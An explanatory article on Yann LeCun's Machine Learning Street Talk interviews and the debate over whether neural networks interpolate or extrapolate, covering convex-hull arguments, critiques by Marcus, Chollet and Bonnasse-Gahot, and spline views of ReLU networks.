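# Yann LeCun's interviews on Machine Learning Street Talk

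## When did LeCun appear on Machine Learning Street Talk, and what was discussed?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the approach to artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a long-form podcast and YouTube channel about AI research, published two interviews with him, both in 2022. Episode 61 was about whether a neural network, given an input that was not in its training data, fills a gap between known examples (interpolation) or goes beyond them (extrapolation). LeCun held that in practice it always extrapolates. Episode 86 was shorter and dealt with how machines should learn.

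### LeCun and the podcast

LeCun received his doctorate in Paris in 1987. As a doctoral student, he proposed an early form of backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's internal settings to reduce its errors. He joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988 and led the development of convolutional networks there. These networks pass small filters across an image, so they process a pen stroke the same way wherever it appears. An early use was reading handwriting, and NCR, among other companies, deployed a cheque-reading system that LeCun had helped build. He moved to New York University in 2003 and became the first director of Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013.

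LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The citation, quoted by Penn Engineering, credits them with breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". At the time of both interviews he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#86* give that title and also describe him as a professor at New York University. He has since left Meta, and in December 2025 he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which works on models that predict how the physical world behaves. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs.

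Tim Scarfe, who has a doctorate, runs Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), and Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. By its own description, the show covers AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind "with the hype surgically removed". Episodes often run well over an hour and get quite technical. Bengio was a guest seven weeks after LeCun's first interview, according to the dates in one MLST episode list. The show had 252 episodes by 31 May 2026. Three are relevant here, including one that is not an interview but could easily be mistaken for one.

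| Date | Episode | Length | LeCun's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 May 2020 | ICLR 2020: Yann LeCun and Energy-Based Models | 2 h 12 min | None: the hosts discuss a talk he gave |
| 4 January 2022 | #61, Interpolation, Extrapolation and Linearisation | about 3 h 19 min | Interview, about 53 minutes |
| 11 December 2022 | #86, SSL, Data Augmentation, Reward isn't enough | 30 min | Interview, about 18 minutes |

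### Training data as points in space

A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. People train it by feeding it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. The goal is generalisation, which means producing good outputs for new items. The score on the training examples matters much less, since a lookup table could get them all right.

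The dispute in episode 61 depends on picturing data geometrically. A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a list of 784 brightness values. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 784 values fix a point in a 784-dimensional space. A training set is then a cloud of points, and the online essay *The Extrapolation Problem* also starts from this picture. A new image is one more point, so we can ask where it falls relative to the cloud.

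Interpolation and extrapolation are easy to tell apart in one dimension. Someone with temperature readings for nine and eleven o'clock can estimate the temperature at ten by interpolation. Estimating the temperature at three in the afternoon is extrapolation, which is much riskier. Machine learning researchers use both words more loosely. *Extrapolation Learning*, a University of Illinois Chicago project page, uses "interpolation" for generalising to new items from the same distribution as the training data, and says that current systems have a hard time with anything more novel. In that usage, calling a network an interpolator is a criticism, because it implies that the network can handle little beyond the kind of data it was trained on.

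But the condition "between the known examples" becomes harder to meet as dimensions are added. If there are 1,000 training items and the coordinates are independent of one another (an unrealistic assumption), the chance that a new item's first coordinate falls between the smallest and largest training values is 999/1001, or about 99.8%. The chance that all 784 coordinates fall within their training ranges is about 21%. A small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, has 3,072 coordinates, and the chance is about 0.2%.

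Real pixels are far from independent (neighbours tend to match), so these figures are only an illustration. On the other hand, the definition of interpolation in LeCun's paper is stricter than staying inside the range on every coordinate. The underlying problem is called the curse of dimensionality. The volume of a space grows so fast with the number of dimensions that any data set anyone could collect covers it very thinly.

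### Episode 61, January 2022

On 29 June 2021, LeCun wrote in a Twitter reply to the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker that in high dimension everything is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), which appeared on 18 October, supported the claim with a theorem and experiments. Randall Balestriero, the first author, was a postdoctoral researcher working with LeCun at Meta.

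MLST built episode 61 around that paper. According to the show's episode notes, LeCun thinks it "specious" to say that neural networks interpolate, because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation. MLST also wrote that the discussion "completely changed" how the hosts think about neural networks, though their reaction isn't evidence that LeCun was right.

According to the timestamps in the notes, LeCun's interview runs from 48:19 to 1:40:51 in the audio version. It follows a 12-minute preamble and segments introducing linearisation (16 minutes), interpolation (19 minutes) and the curse of dimensionality (about half a minute). LeCun's name comes first in the title, but his co-author Balestriero has the rest of the episode, roughly 98 minutes, which is nearly twice as long as LeCun's interview.

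Part of the reason is that the episode had a second subject. Machine Learning Street Talk, in its video description for episode 86, calls the earlier show a special edition on extrapolation and on *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks*, a paper by Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk. A spline is a curve or surface assembled from simple pieces. Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with a switch that lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In any region of the input space where no switch flips, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The network is therefore made up of flat pieces, possibly an enormous number of them, and training moves the boundaries between them. "Linearisation" in the episode's title probably refers to something close to this.

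In the patchwork picture, a new input always falls in some piece, and the network applies that piece's formula whether or not training examples surround the input. So two people can agree completely on how the network computes its answer and still disagree on the main question, which is whether to call the result interpolation.

### Episode 86, December 2022

Scarfe recorded the second interview live at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine learning conferences. The episode, *#86* (2022), lasts half an hour, with LeCun in the first 18 minutes and Balestriero after him. Its title lists self-supervised learning ("SSL"), data augmentation, and "Reward isn't enough" as topics.

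Self-supervised learning means training a model to predict one part of its input from another, so that nobody has to label anything. Large language models learn mostly this way, by predicting the next piece of text. Getting the same success from images and video is harder, and LeCun had worked on it with Ishan Misra, his co-author on a blog post that called self-supervised learning "the dark matter of intelligence". In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ishan Misra* episode, the host Lex Fridman describes the aim as leaving a robot to watch YouTube all night and finding a much smarter robot in the morning. (Fridman had come across Misra on MLST, which he calls "excellent".)

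Data augmentation means making altered copies of a training item, for instance by cropping, flipping or recolouring a photograph, while keeping its subject recognisable. It is essential to one family of self-supervised methods. These methods train a network to give two altered copies of the same picture nearly the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network. The network could do this trivially by giving every picture the same embedding. Contrastive methods prevent this by pushing the embeddings of different pictures apart. Non-contrastive methods prevent it by other means, such as a penalty when the embeddings vary too little.

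Balestriero's half of the episode is mostly about a paper he wrote with LeCun that connects both kinds of method to older "spectral" techniques. Those techniques use a table of which items are similar to calculate coordinates that place those items close together. The connection matters because the older techniques have a well-developed mathematical theory, while people had found many of the newer methods by trial and error.

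The third topic is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. "Reward isn't enough" reverses the title of *Reward is Enough*, a paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could by itself produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Machine Learning Street Talk's video description lists that paper as a reference, along with LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which sets out a different design centred on a learned model of the world.

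LeCun is an author of seven of the 13 papers on the list. The oldest line of work is his research with Patrice Simard on making a recogniser insensitive to small shifts and rotations of its input, a forerunner of today's data augmentation. The other papers include SimCLR, a contrastive method from Hinton's group at Google, and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing patches of an image. The list is good evidence of which subjects came up, but not of what LeCun said about them. The slogan in the title is the show's wording.

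### The 2020 episode and the written record

In *ICLR 2020* (19 May 2020), Connor Shorten, Yannic Kilcher and Scarfe spend over two hours reacting to LeCun's keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, which he and Bengio had founded in 2013. Most of the keynote was about self-supervised learning, energy-based models and manifold learning. LeCun is not a guest on the episode, although its title includes his name and podcast directories list it alongside the others.

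An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to a combination of things. The energy is low if they fit together and high if they don't. Given the first half of a video and several candidate endings, the model should give the plausible endings low energy, so it can make a prediction by searching for a low-energy ending. The hosts admitted that they had not heard of such models before. LeCun had been working on them since the 2000s, and LeCun and Manyika still list them among his main interests. Manifold learning starts from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface within the huge space of possible pixel values. LeCun's critics later used that idea in the argument over extrapolation.

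Recordings of both 2022 interviews are public, as audio and on YouTube, but the written record is limited. Episode 61 has a short summary and six timestamps, and episode 86 has two biographies, two timestamps and the reference list. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of episode 86 to its users. MLST's own notes from 2022 don't link to transcripts, though its notes from 2025 and 2026 usually do. The notes directly attribute only one view to LeCun, the one about interpolation being specious, and they paraphrase it. His reasoning is better documented in the paper itself and in interviews with published transcripts, such as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode, which has chapters on self-supervised learning and data augmentation.

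LeCun does not appear as a guest on the episodes that MLST released between late January and 10 August 2026, but other guests discussed his ideas. Jeff Beck talked about LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture in January, and the physicist Matthieu Wyart argued in August for predicting internal representations instead of raw text. Balestriero had returned alone in February 2025 to talk for 78 minutes about splines and the geometry of networks.

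Scarfe has also returned to the question of episode 61. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that current AI systems lack creativity, and they approvingly quote a textbook's judgement that neural networks interpolate well within the space of their training and extrapolate poorly outside it. Scarfe was using the two words in much the way LeCun had objected to four years earlier, in an interview that had "completely changed" his and his co-hosts' thinking.

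## Why did LeCun say that neural networks always extrapolate?

LeCun's claim rests on a strict definition of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues say that a new data point is an interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data or on its boundary. Anything else is an extrapolation. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a set of points, and in two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The authors argue that once data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lands inside. Even the smallest images in common use have several hundred. (A spreadsheet with five columns is another matter, so the "always" in the paper's title applies only to high dimension.)

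### What it takes to be inside the hull

Algebraically, a point is in the hull if it equals a weighted average of training points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. A computer can test this by searching for such weights, without constructing the hull.

A new photograph of a dog is inside the hull only if some weighted average of the training photographs reproduces it exactly, pixel by pixel. Such averages look like multiple exposures, so it would be surprising if a new photograph ever met this condition.

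Both the definition and the basic finding in LeCun's paper had precedents. The paper traces the two words to work by Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, where extrapolation meant predicting the future of a random process from its past, and interpolation meant estimating its value between two observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the hull definition for machine learning. Its appendix points out that extrapolation is unavoidable with data of high intrinsic dimension (data that need many variables to describe them), even if the new data come from the same source as the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, which also preceded LeCun's paper, reports that most test images in standard datasets lie considerably outside the hull.

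"Interpolation" has a second technical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Researchers say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when its error on the training data is zero, like a curve that passes through every dot on a graph. The "interpolation threshold" is the size at which a network first reaches zero training error. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how, as networks get larger, their error on new data first falls, then rises around this threshold, and then often falls again.

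A network can have zero training error even if every test image lies outside the hull. Training error measures how well a model fits the examples it learned from, whereas we can check whether a new input is inside the hull without having a model at all. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers about this difference, although they then somewhat confusingly use "interpolation regime" for points inside the hull.

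### How many training points would be enough?

Adding training data enlarges the hull, but "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" argues on theoretical grounds that making it large enough to contain new samples would take an infeasible amount of data.

Their main theorem concerns N training points and one new point, all drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which is densest at the centre and thins out equally in all directions. As they state it, when d grows, the chance that the new point falls in the hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 51 points for d = 20, about 10^13 for d = 100, and about 10^115 for d = 784 (a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels). These numbers only illustrate the growth, because the theorem describes a limit and may not be accurate at any particular d.

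"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" wrongly credits the theorem to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, though the mistake doesn't hurt LeCun's case. Bárány and Füredi studied a different question: if points are drawn uniformly from a ball, will every point be a corner of the hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others? In d dimensions, the answer changes from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not" at around 2^(d/2) points. In 100 dimensions, some 10^13 random points in a ball would probably all be corners. In a square, just ten random points have less than a 0.1% chance of all being corners, according to a formula by Pavel Valtr that LeCun's paper quotes.

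Getting one particular new point inside the hull is harder than getting any point at all inside. For a Gaussian cloud, half of the theorem as printed can still be proved. The hull can contain the new point only if some training point lies at least as far out in the new point's direction. Otherwise a flat wall would separate the new point from the whole training set. Averaged over the possible positions of the new point, the chance that a given training point lies that far out is at most half of 2^(-d/2). The chance that at least one of N training points does is at most N times that bound. If N is below 2^(d/2)/d, the chance is less than 1/(2d), which goes to zero as d grows.

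But if N is twice the threshold, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/d, which also goes to zero, whereas under the printed theorem the chance should go to one. In 7 dimensions, the printed formula gives a threshold of fewer than two points, but Balestriero and colleagues needed about 250 points in their simulation to give a new point an even chance.

*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives the right threshold for a new point drawn uniformly from a ball. With d dimensions, the number of points must grow roughly like d^(d/2), which is faster than any exponential. The formula implies that an even chance of interpolation takes about 10^12 points in 20 dimensions, 10^93 in 100 and 10^1079 in 784. The theorem in LeCun's paper therefore greatly understates how much data is needed for interpolation.

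This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In two dimensions, the points within 95% of a disc's radius cover 90% of its area. In 100 dimensions, the points within 95% of a ball's radius fill only 0.6% of its volume. A new random point is therefore almost certain to be near the surface, where the hull's flat faces leave most of the space outside the hull.

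### Why simple data can still fall outside

Real images are not randomly scattered, so an obvious reply is that they may lie on or near a manifold, the thin curved surface that manifold learning assumes. The number of variables needed to describe the data is the intrinsic dimension, and the number used to record them is the ambient dimension. If the intrinsic dimension is low, the curse of dimensionality may not apply.

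A circle shows what is wrong with this reply. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, specifies any point on it. However many training points lie on the circle, their convex hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points. A new point on the circle is therefore outside the hull unless it coincides with a training point. Even if a million training points left only tiny gaps, the new point would still be an extrapolation.

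The same thing happens with pictures. If a single white pixel moves along a row of 28 pixels that are otherwise black, one number, its position, describes each picture in the series. But blending the picture that has the white pixel in third place with the one that has it in fifth place gives two grey pixels, not a white pixel in fourth place. None of the 28 pictures is a blend of the others, and the smallest flat space that contains them all has 27 dimensions. By contrast, dimming a photograph changes all its pixels in proportion, so the dimmed versions lie on a straight line, and any version between two others is inside their hull.

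Balestriero and colleagues conclude that what counts is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, where "flat" means a line, a plane or their higher-dimensional equivalents. They tested this with three kinds of artificial data, using 500,000 random trials for their estimates:

- For a Gaussian cloud in two to seven dimensions, the number of training points needed for an even chance rose exponentially, from about 10 to about 250.
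- For a winding one-dimensional curve in two to seven dimensions, the requirement also grew exponentially, although the intrinsic dimension was one throughout.
- For a Gaussian cloud confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, raising the ambient dimension from five to seven made no difference.

This comparison is well designed, since it changes one kind of dimension while holding another fixed, but it covers only very small dimensions. Its conclusion is also a little too neat, because the shape of the data matters too. In a two-dimensional plane, ten points from a Gaussian cloud are enough to give a new point an even chance of being an interpolation, but if the data lie on a circle in that plane, interpolation is even harder, and no finite number of points gives a new one any chance.

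### Tests on real images

The paper then measured what share of test images fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). It started with a few pixels per image and gradually added more. One version used a growing patch from the centre of each image. The other blurred the whole image and kept a growing number of sample points, which preserves the overall layout but loses the detail.

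In both versions, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially and became negligible long before the full image was used. The largest patches had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image. Stopping there is fair because adding pixels to a patch can push test images out of the hull but never bring them in. If a blend of training images matches a new image on every pixel, it also matches on any smaller set of those pixels.

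The decline was steeper for some of the three collections than for others. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" explains the difference using principal component analysis, a method that finds how many linear dimensions account for most of the variation in a dataset. For patches of the same size, MNIST needed the most dimensions and ImageNet the fewest. ImageNet's low number makes sense if neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly the same.

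A critic could object that a trained network makes its final decision from an embedding of the image, so perhaps it interpolates there rather than between raw pixels. LeCun and his coauthors tested this with ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet. They compared it with an untrained copy and with a random projection, which mixes the pixels using random weights. The table shows the percentage of test items inside the hull when they kept 10, 20 and 30 randomly chosen dimensions.

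| Data | Random projection | Untrained ResNet18 | ResNet18 trained on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 83 / 12 / 0 | 94 / 21 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR | 89 / 41 / 15 | 88 / 23 / 0 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 / 48 / 22 | 91 / 30 / 3 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

For ImageNet and the trained network, the share drops from 90% to 26% to 1%. About a million training images were too few to surround most of the test images in 30 dimensions, and ResNet18's final embedding has 512. The argument about pixels applies here too, so the share for the full embedding can't be higher than 1%. MNIST has the highest share, 14%, but that figure varied a lot with the choice of dimensions (14 ± 12).

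*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports that test images also fell considerably outside the hull in the 64-dimensional final layer of a ResNet. But in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used a second network to compress embeddings to a handful of dimensions, instead of picking dimensions at random, and found most test points inside the hull. This result became one of the main objections to LeCun's argument.

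### Why the pictures suggest otherwise

Researchers often reduce high-dimensional data to two dimensions to plot them. In these plots, new points usually fall among the old ones, which may be part of why "interpolation" seems the natural word.

The paper tested eight popular methods for making these plots on all the corners of a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in more dimensions, because the right answer is known in that case. In eight dimensions there are 256 corners, and none of them is in the hull of the others. (Each coordinate of a corner is at one of its two extremes, and an average of points can reach an extreme only if every point in it is at that extreme.) All eight methods lost this information, and the plots gave a strong false impression of interpolation. Most of these methods try to keep near neighbours together, so a plot can show correctly which points are close without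 showing which points surround which.

The paper also makes a more theoretical argument about methods that preserve distances. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that N points can be compressed to a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of N while nearly preserving all the distances between them. But if interpolation in D dimensions takes around 2^D points, the logarithm of N is itself proportional to D, and with the constants in the lemma, the compressed version would need more dimensions than the original. A dataset small enough for the lemma to be useful is therefore almost certainly too small for interpolation, unless it lies in a flat subspace of much lower dimension.

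### What the authors concluded

The first of Balestriero and colleagues' two conclusions is that the models people use in practice are extrapolating. This is the sense in which LeCun, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, rejected the usual description of neural networks as interpolators. Given the definition of extrapolation, the evidence for this conclusion is very strong, and correcting the theorem makes it stronger.

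The second is that a point's position relative to the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. Some of these models perform at a superhuman level, so the paper describes extrapolation in this sense as "not necessarily to be avoided". And if nearly every test item is outside the hull, being outside can't explain why a model gets some items right and others wrong. The table gives another reason, which the paper doesn't state explicitly. On ImageNet, the trained and untrained versions of ResNet18 have almost the same share of test images inside the hull, although only the trained version has learned to recognise images.

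The support for the second conclusion is less direct, because the experiments measure where test items lie, not how accurately a network classifies them. For example, they do not compare accuracy just outside the hull with accuracy far from it. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" does not claim that geometry is irrelevant, and it expresses the hope that other researchers will find geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that do correspond to how well a model generalises.

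## Does the argument show that deep learning is more than interpolation?

The argument shows that deep learning is more than interpolation only if interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues list as a misconception the belief that the best algorithms "work so well because of their ability to correctly interpolate training data". They showed that new data almost never fall inside the hull, but the best-known people who held that belief used the word differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, meant that networks fail on inputs that differ systematically from their training data. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, meant that networks move between known examples along a learned manifold. LeCun's theorem and experiments refute neither claim.

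### Marcus and the odd numbers

In July 2021, soon after LeCun's Twitter reply to Pinker, Marcus argued from an experiment he had first published in 1998. A network must output the same binary number it receives (the identity function), but it trains only on even numbers. It learns those, copies some unseen even numbers correctly, and fails on every odd one. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus gives the example of 15 (1111 in binary), for which the network answered 14 (1110).

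The network fails on odd numbers because even numbers end in 0, so the last input is 0 in every training example. Training changes a connection in proportion to the input it carries, so the connections from the last input never change. The correct last output is also always 0 during training, so the network learns to produce 0 there. When the last input is 1, the network hasn't learned to copy it. Adding more digits doesn't help. A 784-digit version would have as many dimensions as a small image, but the last digit would still be 0 throughout training.

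The hull definition can't be used to detect this problem. Suppose the network trains on 2, 4, 8 and 12, as in one of Marcus's examples. Four-digit binary numbers are corners of a hypercube, and no corner is in the hull of the others. Both 14 and 15 are therefore extrapolations in LeCun's sense, but the network gets 14 right and 15 wrong. Distance doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, because 13 and 14 each differ from 12 in one binary digit and the network gets only 14 right.

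The direction of the change matters. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) describe the odd numbers as displaced at right angles to the space that contains the training data. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Toby Ord uses "hyperpolation" for generalising outside the subspace or manifold of the existing data, a term that fits this case better than "interpolation" or "extrapolation".

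One reply to Marcus is that the task has no single right answer, because "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, which is 0" fit the training data equally well. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that a network's inputs and outputs are separate spaces, so there may be no unique identity function between them. This is a fair point about the mathematics. But Marcus (2003) had already acknowledged in *Relations between Variables* that both rules fit, and observed that people nearly always choose the first. A network meant to generalise as people do should also copy every digit.

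A different reply is that the failure is easy to fix. Mitchell and colleagues trained networks on the even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the odd numbers from 1 to 31. A plain one-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, and a convolutional network had 0.00003. A convolutional network reuses its filters at every position, so what it learns about the other digits carries over to the last one. This is a rather good answer for LeCun, since he developed convolutional networks. Mitchell and colleagues also fixed the failure by swapping the codes for 0 and 1, so that the last input was always active in training. They call this a "cheap hack", since it would fail if the training data had more than one fixed digit.

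Marcus can accept these results. He points out in his chapter that a network with one input for the whole number, rather than one per digit, can hardly avoid generalising the identity function. He claims that such a network implements a rule that applies to any value of a variable, and that training the usual networks in the usual way doesn't reliably produce such a rule. In the convolutional case, the designer supplied the crucial assumption that all positions should be treated alike.

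### Chollet and the manifold

On 19 October 2021, the day after LeCun's paper appeared, Chollet argued that interpolation in deep learning means moving along a learned approximation of the data's manifold, not averaging pixels. His example was a photograph of a single number. The photograph may have 12 million dimensions, but the underlying information is one number, and a model that extracts that number can interpolate along a line.

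Chollet added the condition that the training examples must sample the manifold densely, and he made an exception for discrete problems such as finding primes. You can't infer whether 9 is prime from knowing that 7 and 11 are, because primality doesn't vary smoothly from one number to the next. His version therefore implies that deep learning should work well where the data are smooth and plentiful, and badly elsewhere.

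The results in LeCun's paper don't show whether deep learning is more than interpolation. For example, a new point on a circle is outside the convex hull of the old ones. But if the model represents points by their angles, the new point falls between two known angles, which Chollet would call interpolation.

LeCun's better reply is a point he made in June, before Chollet's argument, that finding the manifold is much harder than fitting a curve. The network isn't given the angle, or the number in the photograph. It has to work out from millions of pixel values which few quantities matter, and after that the interpolation is easy. This seems right, and it is the strongest form of LeCun's case, but it doesn't depend on convex hulls or really contradict Chollet. He can agree that learning the manifold is hard and still hold that the result works only near the data.

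The computer vision researcher David Picard objected that image manifolds are disconnected. For example, a shape halfway between a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 may not be a digit, so no path of valid examples would connect them. This limits Chollet's picture to movement within each piece of the manifold. That may be enough for recognising digits, because a new 0 only has to be near other 0s.

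### A test of the manifold reply

Bonnasse-Gahot tested the manifold argument experimentally in July 2022, using two kinds of network trained on MNIST digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and the other was a convolutional network. In each case, the last layer before the decision had 128 dimensions.

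Bonnasse-Gahot then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct them. He fed the reconstructions back into the original network and measured its accuracy. If accuracy held up, the compression had kept the information the network needed. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, the method recovered the correct dimension.

Eight dimensions, and in some cases four, were enough to match the original accuracy. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. With bottlenecks of up to eight dimensions, almost all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating in the compressed space by LeCun's definition.

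This result is weaker than it first looks. In eight dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will surround most new points from the same source almost whatever the network does, so the informative finding is that so few dimensions preserved the accuracy. The layer also comes just before the network sorts images into ten categories, when most of the processing is done, so it isn't surprising that a few numbers can describe what remains. LeCun could reasonably say that the earlier layers did the hard part by finding this simple space.

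The second half of the study is more useful. With a 16-dimensional bottleneck, about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether being inside made a correct answer more likely. The effect was small and unreliable. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor, and the models more often misclassified images far from any training example, even when those images were inside the hull. The multilayer perceptrons on CIFAR-10 were an exception for some distance measures, but they were poor models.

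Bonnasse-Gahot proposes that interpolation is better defined as closeness to the training data, and concludes that ordinary networks do interpolate. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with LeCun's paper that position relative to the convex hull is a poor guide to accuracy, but finds that closeness to the training data is a fairly good one.

The study doesn't test Marcus's claim, because its training and test images come from the same collections. What people learn can also fade with distance from the training examples, as it does in networks. Marcus's chapter describes an experiment in which people adapted to secretly altered feedback while pointing at targets, and the adaptation declined rapidly with distance from the trained locations.

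### What a network does outside its training range

The other half of episode 61 was about linearisation. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, an expanded version of their spline paper, prove that a large class of networks, including the standard convolutional ones, are affine splines. In region ω of its input space, such a network computes

f(x) = A_ω x + c_ω

where A_ω is a table of slopes and c_ω a list of constants, both the same throughout the region. The result is exact for networks whose switches are piecewise linear. The most common such switch is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). For smooth switches the formula is an approximation, though it can be as close as one likes.

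A very small network shows what this implies. Suppose we want to learn the square of a number from four examples: 0, 1, 2 and 3, with squares 0, 1, 4 and 9. A network with three ReLU units can fit them perfectly:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The switches flip at 0, 1 and 2, which gives four regions. Below 0 all three units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and the output is x. Between 1 and 2 the first two are on, and the output is x + 2(x − 1), or 3x − 2. Above 2 all three are on, and the output is 5x − 6.

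| Input | Formula in that region | Network's output | True square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | x | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 3x − 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 5x − 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 5x − 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 5x − 6 | 44 | 100 |

The error is never more than 0.25 between the training points, but it grows without limit outside them. The training data end at 3, yet the network uses the same formula for 10, which isn't interpolation, as for 2.5, which is interpolation by anyone's definition.

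More units would extend the range over which the fit is good, but a feedforward ReLU network has finitely many linear regions. Far enough out in any direction, it follows a single linear formula, so no network of this kind can square every number. It can represent the identity function everywhere, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for all x. Far from its data, the network is right only if the formula it follows there matches the true function.

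Training often doesn't find the matching formula even when one exists. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks learned to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5 and were then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. Errors rose steeply on both sides of the training range for every nonlinear activation function tested, though they were smaller for functions that can learn to be nearly linear.

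Balestriero has since used the spline picture mainly to study how the regions move during training. His MLST interview, *Want to Understand Neural Networks?* (2025), has "elastic origami" in its title. "Origami" probably refers to how boundaries from later layers fold where they cross boundaries from earlier ones. The show's notes list segments on grokking, resistance to adversarial examples and detecting toxic text in LLMs.

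In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk describe grokking, in which a network acquires a desired property long after its training error has reached nearly zero. They trained a small network on MNIST and mapped the regions in a two-dimensional slice through three training images. When the training error first approached zero, small regions were densely packed around those images, and the network's output was sensitive to slight changes in them. After about 37 times more training, the slice had half as many regions, and nearly all had moved to the boundary between digit classes, so the function around the training images had probably become much smoother.

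So two networks can have the same near-zero training error and behave quite differently very close to the training points. However, the improvement here was in robustness to small disturbances, not in handling a new kind of input. According to the paper, its analysis doesn't fully cover transformers, the networks behind LLMs, although they contain the networks it studies as building blocks.

### Which disagreements are about words?

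Whether an ordinary test photograph counts as interpolation depends on how the word is defined. LeCun says it doesn't, because the photograph is outside the convex hull of the training data. Chollet says it does if the network has learned a well-sampled manifold, and Bonnasse-Gahot says it does if the photograph is close to the training data. All three could accept the same measurements. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich takes the opposite extreme from LeCun. Mitchell and colleagues quote him as replying to Marcus that no method extrapolates, because apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the new case look like the old ones.

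They answer Dietterich with the example of Halley's comet. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the comet's return, although its orbit took twice as long as any Newton had known. The achievement was finding a law that held for a new body, even if one calls the prediction interpolation in the space of Newtonian orbits.

That leaves the factual question of whether training can give a network a rule that still works when the inputs change systematically. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure, "extrapolation uncertainty". It is how badly models of some class that are perfect on the range of possible training inputs could do on an input at most a distance δ outside that range. It is zero when δ is zero. Marcus's plain network has a large extrapolation uncertainty, because models that agree on every even number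 can disagree completely about the last digit of an odd one. A convolutional design rules out most of those models in advance. This measure is close to the kind of definition that LeCun and his coauthors had hoped for in their paper.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some networks do learn such rules. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studied a task in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. The problem is discrete, and changing any one digit reverses the answer. Recurrent networks, which apply the same step to each new digit, were trained only on short strings. Some then solved strings of any length, even thousands of times longer than those in training.

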